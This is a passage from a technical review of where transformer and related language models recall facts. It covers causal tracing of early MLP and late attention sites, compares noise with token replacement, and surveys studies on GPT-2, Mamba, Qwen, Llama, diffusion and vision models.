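*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traced a similar process to individual heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, carried the country's name to the last token. The layer 9 head also did part of the conversion, because its weights mapped some countries directly to their capitals. The MLP in layer 10 then completed the conversion, and the capital overtook the country for the first time. Lv and colleagues report that the pattern generally held in larger models and for products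 and their developers, so it may not be limited to one-to-one relations.

Vocabulary readout would have missed this MLP because its output was nearly perpendicular to the directions for both the country and the capital, and on its own gave each a probability of about zero. But the output raised the capital relative to the country. Lv and colleagues isolated the part of the output that didn't simply rescale earlier information. Within the plane of the two words, that part pointed roughly from the country to the capital (a cosine similarity of 0.946). An MLP like this would not count as an extraction, so the 31.3 percent figure for GPT-2 XL probably understates what last-token MLPs contribute.

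A more recent experiment appears to show late MLPs playing a much larger role than late attention. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer at the last token with its output from another prompt. They then held later components at their original values to see which ones had passed on the change. Holding both late attention and late MLPs fixed removed 82 percent of the effect. Of the total effect, 57 percent was unique to late MLPs, 17 percent was unique to late attention, and 8 percent was shared between them.

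These numbers apply to one particular swap, and the swapped output mainly carries information about the relation. When the other prompt had the same relation, the swap's effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081 on Guo and colleagues' scale; when it had the same subject, the effect fell only to 0.172. Information about the relation was already at the last token, so attention didn't need to bring it there. For attention in layer 9, by contrast, the swap's effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the other prompt had the same subject and changed little when it had the same relation. The late head with the largest effect was the layer 9 head that Lv and colleagues had found carrying country names.

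## Does the finding hold under other methods and in other models?

The original traces used Gaussian noise, damaged only the subject, restored ten layers at a time, and covered only GPT models. Later researchers have varied each of these choices, but most studied the early site, so there is less evidence about late attention.

### Swapping the subject

Noise gives the model embeddings unlike any it was trained on, and may disrupt it in ways unrelated to factual recall. Token replacement avoids this problem by replacing the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in", which is an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

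Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with token replacement. Depending on the window size, the peak was two to five times as high under noise. They don't conclude that noise gives illusory results, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

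The windows also exaggerated the early peak. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed effects of restoring each layer separately. A block of clean outputs may keep damaged information from flowing back in between the restored layers. Several layers together may also do something that none of them can do alone.

Zhang and Nanda's tests on factual recall covered only MLPs. The late attention peak was measured with the same noise and the same kind of window, so its height is doubtful for the same reasons, but their results don't show how much it would shrink.

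Another of Zhang and Nanda's experiments does involve late attention, though with names instead of facts. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". A few heads at the last token, called name movers, copy the name they attend to. On undamaged prompts, their attention to the right name averaged 0.58. Noise on the second "John" reduced this to 0.26, with 0.21 going to the other name. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads switched to "John" and otherwise attended as before.

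They then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. With token replacement, this brought back the model's full preference for the right name (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but with noise it brought back only about half (0.49).

This disruption should affect the two sites differently. Restoring an attention output at the last token inserts the stored clean result, so it doesn't matter where the damaged head was attending. Restoring a value at the subject helps only if later heads then read it, which noise can prevent. That alone would make the early site look weaker under noise, yet the early MLP peak was higher with noise than with token replacement. One possible explanation is that after a swap to the Colosseum, the rest of the run supports "Rome", and a restored value has to overcome that support. If so, token replacement would probably lower the late attention peak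 too.

### Token replacement at the last token

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts from six relations at both sites, using token replacement (for example, swapping Michael Jordan for Pelé). They mainly studied Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model that has neither attention nor MLP layers. Each of its blocks has a path that brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does, and a gate that uses the current token's vector to regulate what passes through.

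Restoring the outputs of the attention-like path, ten layers at a time, had a large effect only at the late site. Restoring the output of the whole block had large effects at both sites. When Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of the path and the gate, the late effect disappeared but much of the early one remained.

The shift from one token to the other was also abrupt. Up to layer 46, restoring the hidden state at the last subject token recovered much of the answer. Beyond that layer it did almost nothing, while restoring the hidden state at the last token recovered the answer completely. A late site can therefore appear without noise and in a model that isn't a transformer. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from the task of predicting text from left to right, whatever the architecture.

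The same traces on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, showed effects from MLP outputs at the early site but not at the late one. Information about the right subject still has to reach the last token through attention, and the MLPs there seem to add little. This supports the original division of labour between early MLPs and late attention, but it doesn't show how much of the attention peak in GPT-2 XL would remain without noise.

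### What damage to the subject misses

As the Space Needle example showed, adding noise to the subject can't reveal a component that does the same thing in both runs, even if the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that token replacement has the same limit. In a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads, replacing her name with Joe Biden's reveals the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that favour countries in general.

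Relation heads at the last token come close to this case, though noise can still change their output slightly by altering the attention weights or spreading to the relation's tokens. The late peak in GPT-2 XL therefore measures how well late attention restores information about the subject, and leaves out most of what attention does with the relation.

Restoration can also miss components that work only in combination. If the answer requires both A and B and the noise has damaged both, restoring only one of them won't recover the answer. This is a reason to restore a window of layers at once, even though windows tend to exaggerate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that breaking one component in a clean run would reveal the dependence. But breaking one component can miss its role when either is enough, because the other can still produce the answer.

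### Tracing the relation

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to the relation's tokens and left the subject intact, to find where the model processes the relation. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the effects were concentrated at the last relation token, which was also the last token of the prompt. The average effect across layers was 2.23 percent there and at most 0.06 percent at any other position. The contrast was the same in GPT-J (3.15 against 0.06) and in Llama 2, though the effects in Llama 2 were much smaller (0.06 against 0.02).

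At the last token, MLP outputs had larger effects than attention outputs, and the active MLP layers extended from the early layers to well past the middle. The two experiments damage different things, which may explain why this result seems to reverse the original one. In the original traces, attention had to bring all the missing information to the last token. Here the noise damages the last token, so some of the missing information is local to that token, and MLPs can help recover it without attention. The small effects at other tokens are also less informative than they look, because restoring an output there does not remove the noise at the last token.

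Liu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on noise. They applied vocabulary readout to the last token's hidden states and measured what share of the top 50 words suited the relation, such as countries for a prompt about citizenship. The share rose until about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL. Blocking the MLP layers at this token reduced this share much more than blocking attention did. These MLPs seem to assemble the possible answers, which fits the finding that last-token MLPs in Pythia support a whole category.

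They also edited the MLP in layer 36, using its input at the last token as the key. The new fact carried over to 71.5 percent of paraphrases, compared with 96.4 percent for ROME. But the model still preferred the correct answer for 78.5 percent of other facts about the same subject, compared with 41.1 percent after ROME. The edit's main side effect was on other subjects. The model kept the old answer for only 35.1 percent of neighbouring subjects without a constraint to protect them, and for 68.6 percent with one. So the vector at the last token seems to identify the relation more sharply than the subject, though it contains enough information about the subject for the constraint to work.

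### Late sites in newer transformers

Several studies have looked for the late site in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two ordinary language models with two that fill in masked words. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, traced three multilingual models and, for comparison, GPT-2 XL. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, studied language models and the vision models built on them. All three studies used noise. They found these effects in the later layers, at the position where the model predicts the answer:

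| Study | Models | Outputs with large effects |
|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, LLaDA 8B, Dream 7B | mainly attention |
| Fierro and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | mainly attention |
| Fierro and colleagues | XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM 9B, mT5-xl | attention and MLPs |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B | attention and MLPs |

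Late attention appears in every row, including those for the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. In these two models, upper-layer attention dominated at the answer position (the first masked token after the prompt). They could in principle have computed much of the answer at the subject, because their attention runs in both directions and the subject's tokens can attend to the relation even when it comes later in the sentence.

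The depth of the site is less certain in Qwen2.5 7B than in GPT-2 XL. The diffusion study also restored ten layers at a time, but ten layers are 36 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers and 21 percent of GPT-2 XL's 48. Fierro and colleagues scaled their windows to 12 percent of each model's depth, or three to five layers.

The results disagree about the MLPs, and Qwen2.5 7B suggests that method is part of the reason, since it appears in two rows with different outcomes. Venhoff and colleagues didn't restore any values. They estimated the effect of restoring each output from a gradient:

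$$\text{score} = \left|\,G\cdot\left(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupted}}\right)\right|$$

Here $x$ is the output of one attention or MLP layer at one token, and $G$ is the rate at which the gap between the clean and corrupted predictions changes as $x$ changes. This gap covers every word in the vocabulary, so an MLP layer can score highly by changing the probabilities of wrong answers. It can also score highly by pushing the prediction further from the clean one, because the score is an absolute value. The diffusion study measured only how far the right answer's probability recovered.

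The choice of measure can't fully explain Fierro and colleagues' result, because attention still dominated in GPT-2 XL when they measured the right answer's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities). The language of the prompt may matter more. When they applied vocabulary readout to individual outputs, MLPs at the last token of XGLM and EuroLLM often produced the answer before any attention layer did. This held for most languages, but in English attention dominated, as in GPT-2 XL. Late MLPs may play a larger part in multilingual models because the answer has to come out in the right language.

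A further experiment by Fierro and colleagues indicates when information about the subject reaches the last token. They took the last token's vector from an English prompt and inserted it into a run on a prompt in another language, with the same relation but a different subject. When the other language was Russian, EuroLLM answered in English with the correct attribute of the Russian prompt's subject in 63.5 percent of cases. So the inserted vector contained the choice of language but did not yet fix the subject. The later layers still had to collect the subject from the Russian prompt, which is consistent with late attention retrieving an attribute on request. The rate varied widely and was only 16.1 percent for Vietnamese.

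### Early attention in Qwen models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found an apparent exception. In Qwen models, and in most DeepSeek models derived from them, attention had strong effects in the earliest layers at the last subject token. This attention can only gather information from the subject's name and the words before it, so it is separate from the late site at the last token.

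Choe and colleagues' tests gave conflicting results on how much the early attention matters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, they restored a clean hidden state but held the attention output at its corrupted value in the layer where attention's effect was most concentrated. The indirect effect fell by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for the same test on an MLP layer. But when they set early attention outputs to zero over five layers, the model produced substantially fewer subject-related words. They suggest that information can take another route around a single attention layer.

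The early attention also remained when every subject was a single token, so it isn't just a way of joining the pieces of a name. A shortage of layers doesn't explain it either, though Meng and colleagues had suggested this explanation for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, but not in GPT-2 small, which has 12.

Choe and colleagues mapped every token but analysed only the last subject token, so their conclusions don't extend to the late site. The diffusion study covers both positions in Qwen2.5 7B. It found both a secondary effect from early attention and the usual attention-dominated site in the upper layers at the end of the prompt.

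### Larger models and images

Evidence from larger models is less specific. For facts about cities, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports a mid-layer trace at the subject and a later trace in four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The paper links the later trace to recalling the attribute, but not to attention or MLPs in particular. Other work uses tracing mainly to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, repeats the original maps, including the one for attention windows, on Gemma 2 2B to select MLP layers for editing.

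Venhoff and colleagues gave three LLaVA vision models a picture of the subject instead of its name, and added noise to the image tokens. On questions the models answered correctly, only the late site was active. Classifiers trained on the hidden states could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle-to-late layers, after the early MLPs had already run.

These models often failed to recall facts that the underlying language model knew. Venhoff and colleagues recovered 35 percent of the lost performance by inserting the language model's early MLP outputs, compared with 16 percent by inserting them at random positions. The early site therefore helps recall, but the late site can operate without it. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy when given pictures, used both sites for images as well as text.
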